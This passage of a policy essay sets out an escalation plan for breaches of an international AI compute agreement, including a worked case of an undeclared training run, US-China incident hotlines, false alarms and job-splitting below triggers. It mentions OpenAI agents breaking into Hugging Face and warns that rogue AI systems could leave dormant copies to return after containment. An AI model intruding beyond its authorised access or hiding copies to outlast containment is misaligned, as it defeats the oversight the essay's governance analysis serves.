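| Preserve logs, contracts and payment records | Any credible report of a breach | 10% that a breach occurred | 1 hour | Operators, under a standing rule | Delete the extra copies after 90 days |
| Notify the other parties | A report of something that could affect them | 20% that it is real | 24 hours | The state or verifier that noticed it | Send a correction |
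| Patch and isolate affected systems | Signs of an intrusion | 30% that a system is affected | 24 hours | The system's owner | Reconnect it after a check |
| Pause large training runs in all parties | A dangerous run at an unknown site | 70% that it is under way | 48 hours | Head of the technical body | Expires after 7 days unless renewed |
| **Location required** | | | | | |
| Inspect the site | Unexplained activity there | 20% that a breach is under way there | 24 hours | Technical body | Withdraw inspectors and clear the site publicly |
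| Pause the suspected chips | Inspectors cannot explain the activity | 50% that those chips are in breach | Immediately | Head of the technical body | Expires after 14 days, with compensation if innocent |
| **Named violator required** | | | | | |
| Suspend a company's access to large groups of chips | Records tie the company to the breach | 80% that it is responsible | Decision within 30 days | Regulators in the states involved | Restore access and compensate |
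| Penalise a state | Evidence that its government ordered the breach | 90% that it did | None | The other parties, without the accuser or the accused | End the penalty when the state complies |

As in the models of deterrence, the confidence required before responding rises with the harm a mistaken attribution would do, and the parties would disagree about how great that harm is. States that fear superintelligence will prefer low thresholds, and states that mainly fear interference in their industries will prefer high ones. But they could argue about this before there is a suspect, when none of them knows whose chips would have to stop running.

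The state penalty in the table applies only if a government ordered the breach. A government that merely failed to supervise or report could face the smaller penalties for carelessness, which require evidence about its own conduct.

Knowing the location would not justify every action a government could take there. The MIRI draft would allow a strike on a data centre as a Protective Action, but a strike is irreversible, so it should require at least as much confidence as penalising a state.

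Actions that don't require identifying a culprit also partly avoid Iklé's problem, that governments may lack the will to respond to a breach. An operator that copies its logs under a standing rule doesn't accuse anyone. The plan would help much less with the last two actions, because a government would still have to confront a company or a state.

### The A-B-C case over a month

In this version of the A-B-C case, A's company has rented 1,000 H100s in B's data centre from C's provider. The chips have been running an undeclared job for six days. At 50 per cent utilisation, they would take 23 days to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP. The verifier does not yet know about the customer.

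On the first day, power meters reveal the unexplained activity. Because false alarms are common, the verifier puts the chance of a forbidden training run at 30 per cent. That is enough for the provider to preserve its records and for the verifier to notify all the parties, including A, without accusing any of them. It also justifies an inspection, and B has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. The chips keep running, adding about 4 per cent of the limit each day.

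On the third day, the inspectors establish that no declared job explains the activity, and their confidence rises to 75 per cent. The head of the technical body pauses the 1,000 chips but not the rest of the data centre. After nine days, the run has used about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than two-fifths of the limit. The run has already breached the draft, which requires approval at 10^22 FLOP, but the pause prevents a worse breach.

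By the end of the first week, the pause has cost about $200,000 in rental income. Courts in C have made the provider hand over the contract, which leads through a reseller to A's company. Investigators are now 90 per cent sure that the run was forbidden and, if it was, 80 per cent sure that A's company was behind it. The probability that the company was behind a forbidden run is therefore 72 per cent. That is below the 80 per cent the plan requires, so the company keeps its access to chips elsewhere. A's government has to answer questions but faces no penalty.

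The pause expires on the 17th day. If the company still has a saved copy of the unfinished model, it could move the copy to another country and finish the run in two more weeks. Gruetzemacher warns that rogue AI systems might similarly leave dormant copies behind and return once containment ends. Inspectors would have to seal or delete every copy they could find before the chips restarted. They might miss some, so the verifier would also watch for a run about as large as the unfinished part.

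After a month, interviews and payment records have raised the two figures to 95 and 90 per cent. Confidence that the company is responsible is now 86 per cent, and the states involved suspend its access to large groups of chips. If there is still only an even chance that A's government gave the order, confidence that it did is 43 per cent, less than half of what the plan requires. The other parties could still ask why A, B and C had not reported the run.

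The outcome depends heavily on the size of the run. With 10,000 H100s, the company would have passed the limit well before the alert on the sixth day. Inspectors might then seize the only copy of the model, but the pause would have come too late to prevent the breach. The pause would also be too late if the verifier first learned about the run when somebody published the model. In those cases, the only useful measures left would be preserving records, searching for copies, warning others and patching vulnerable systems.

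### Hotlines and notification

Notifying other parties seems the easiest item in the plan, and the United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. There are useful precedents in nuclear policy. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971, they also agreed that if an accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war, each would notify the other immediately, even if it did not yet know the cause.

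The American idea for AI seems narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can send such a warning only if it knows the model is one of its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't discover that they were responsible until nine days after their first commands there. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, Washington would have had nothing to report under that rule during those nine days, and Beijing might have wondered whether the United States had attacked.

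A rule modelled on the 1971 agreement would let the victim contact the other government first, to describe an intrusion of unknown origin, send technical details and ask it to check with its developers. OpenAI found the connection partly because it recognised stolen logins, so such a request might produce an answer quickly. Even if it didn't, each government would know what the other had seen.

The US and Chinese governments may have little to report to each other at first. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*) that both would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan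 of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that companies in the United States and China do not currently supply the information an AI safety channel needs. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House accord does not require reports to regulators either. China's government has broad authority over its technology companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

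Companies and governments may also stay silent to avoid blame. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). States could apply the same principle to the notices they send each other. A notice would then count as evidence that the sender had done its duty, and investigators could establish responsibility later. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, likewise separates notification from a later review. It also calls for the two governments to agree on definitions and exchange information routinely before any crisis.

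A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning if they are reciprocal, but says China won't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States defines alone. This is a reason to use a short list of jointly defined incidents rather than an American reporting form.

A channel is also of little use if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Technical staff who exchanged test messages every week would probably be more likely to answer than ministers who had never spoken. But as of mid-November 2026, EconoTimes noted, public statements still did not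 specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

### False alarms and provoked pauses

Automatic responses can make a false alarm expensive. Suppose a verifier raises 120 false alarms a year, as in the earlier example of 1,000 monitored data centres. If each alarm led directly to a two-week pause of 10,000 H100s, the pauses would cost about $800 million a year. If clarification and inspections cleared 95 per cent of the alarms first, the cost would fall to about $40 million. A real training run could continue for a few days during those checks, so the parties might skip the checks when the run looked unusually large.

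Somebody might also provoke a pause deliberately. A rival could plant signs of a breach to stop a competitor's chips, or an opponent of the agreement could cause repeated pauses until governments got tired of them. The parties could compensate innocent operators and charge part of the cost to an accuser that had abused the system, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with inspections, but an anonymous provocateur would not pay. A yearly limit on pauses would protect operators better, but a violator might then use up the limit with false alarms before starting its own forbidden run. The parties could allow pauses beyond the limit if a larger majority approved them.

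The threat of a pause can change behaviour. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading when the market fell 5 per cent and ended it for the day when the fall reached 7 per cent. Regulators abandoned the rule after four trading days because investors seemed to sell faster as the market approached the limit. A developer that expected a pause might also rush to finish its training run or move a copy of the model abroad. This risk is a reason to preserve evidence before announcing an investigation and to pause the suspected chips without notice.

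### Breaches just below the trigger

When triggers are fixed, a violator knows how much it can do before anyone responds. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for this weakness in existing rules on reporting AI incidents. Some categories in California's law apply only if an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyber breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both thresholds. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Californian law has a working procedure for adding up related incidents, although EU rules for banks have one.

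Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three needed no international response. One of the five was a wave of sexual deepfakes, at up to 6,700 an hour, which qualified only because the criteria counted related images together. The researchers would also escalate some events before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model's parameters. The World Health Organization similarly requires governments to report a single case of smallpox. Near misses could also trigger an alert. An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, still did not meet the criteria, so better triggers would not catch everything.

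For a compute agreement, pooling would mean adding up jobs that shared a customer, payment method or piece of code, even if they were in different countries. The verifier could also investigate a random share of gaps too small to trigger an automatic response. If it independently selected each gap for investigation with a one-in-five chance, a violator that split its work into ten small jobs would have an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one investigation. An investigation might still miss the breach, but the violator could no longer be sure of avoiding one by keeping each job below the trigger.

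### Publishing the plan

Violators can learn from a published plan how much time they have to destroy evidence. If they know that inspectors will arrive within 24 hours, they can prepare to erase records within 12. Governments could publish the triggers, deadlines and decision-makers while keeping the positions of sensors and the methods of analysis secret. They could also continuously save copies of important records outside the operator's control, so that a violator would gain little from a warning. Those copies would be a valuable target for spies, so operators would probably insist on encryption that several parties had to unlock together.

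Keeping a response plan secret has its own dangers. If the United States suddenly disconnected its data centres and military networks, China might think it was preparing for war. China would be less likely to misread the disconnection if it had seen the plan and received a notice. Publishing the plan also makes it harder for a government to abandon its commitments when a friendly state is under suspicion, and deterrence depends partly on those commitments.

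### When a rival keeps its chips running

The pause on all sides is the least plausible item in the plan. VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the limited results of September's summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If the two countries cannot yet define an AI incident, they are unlikely to agree to switch off chips soon. Each would also suspect the other of keeping some running.

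A short pause would limit what an honest party could lose. Suppose each country has 1 million H100s and stops all large training runs for seven days, but one secretly keeps 50,000 chips working. The cheater gains about a third of a day of its normal total computing, which would hardly change the race between them. However, 50,000 H100s could perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in that week, 15 times the MIRI limit, so someone could still complete a forbidden run during the pause.

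The two governments could begin with a smaller version. Each might pause one declared data centre while the other's inspectors watched, and either could restart if the other refused access. They could repeat the exercise with more chips each time. Before any crisis in which they suspected each other, they would learn how long a shutdown takes, which customers lose service and whether the meters work, though they would not find hidden chips. Until they agreed to such an exercise, each could still preserve records, patch its own systems and isolate suspicious machines without the other's consent.
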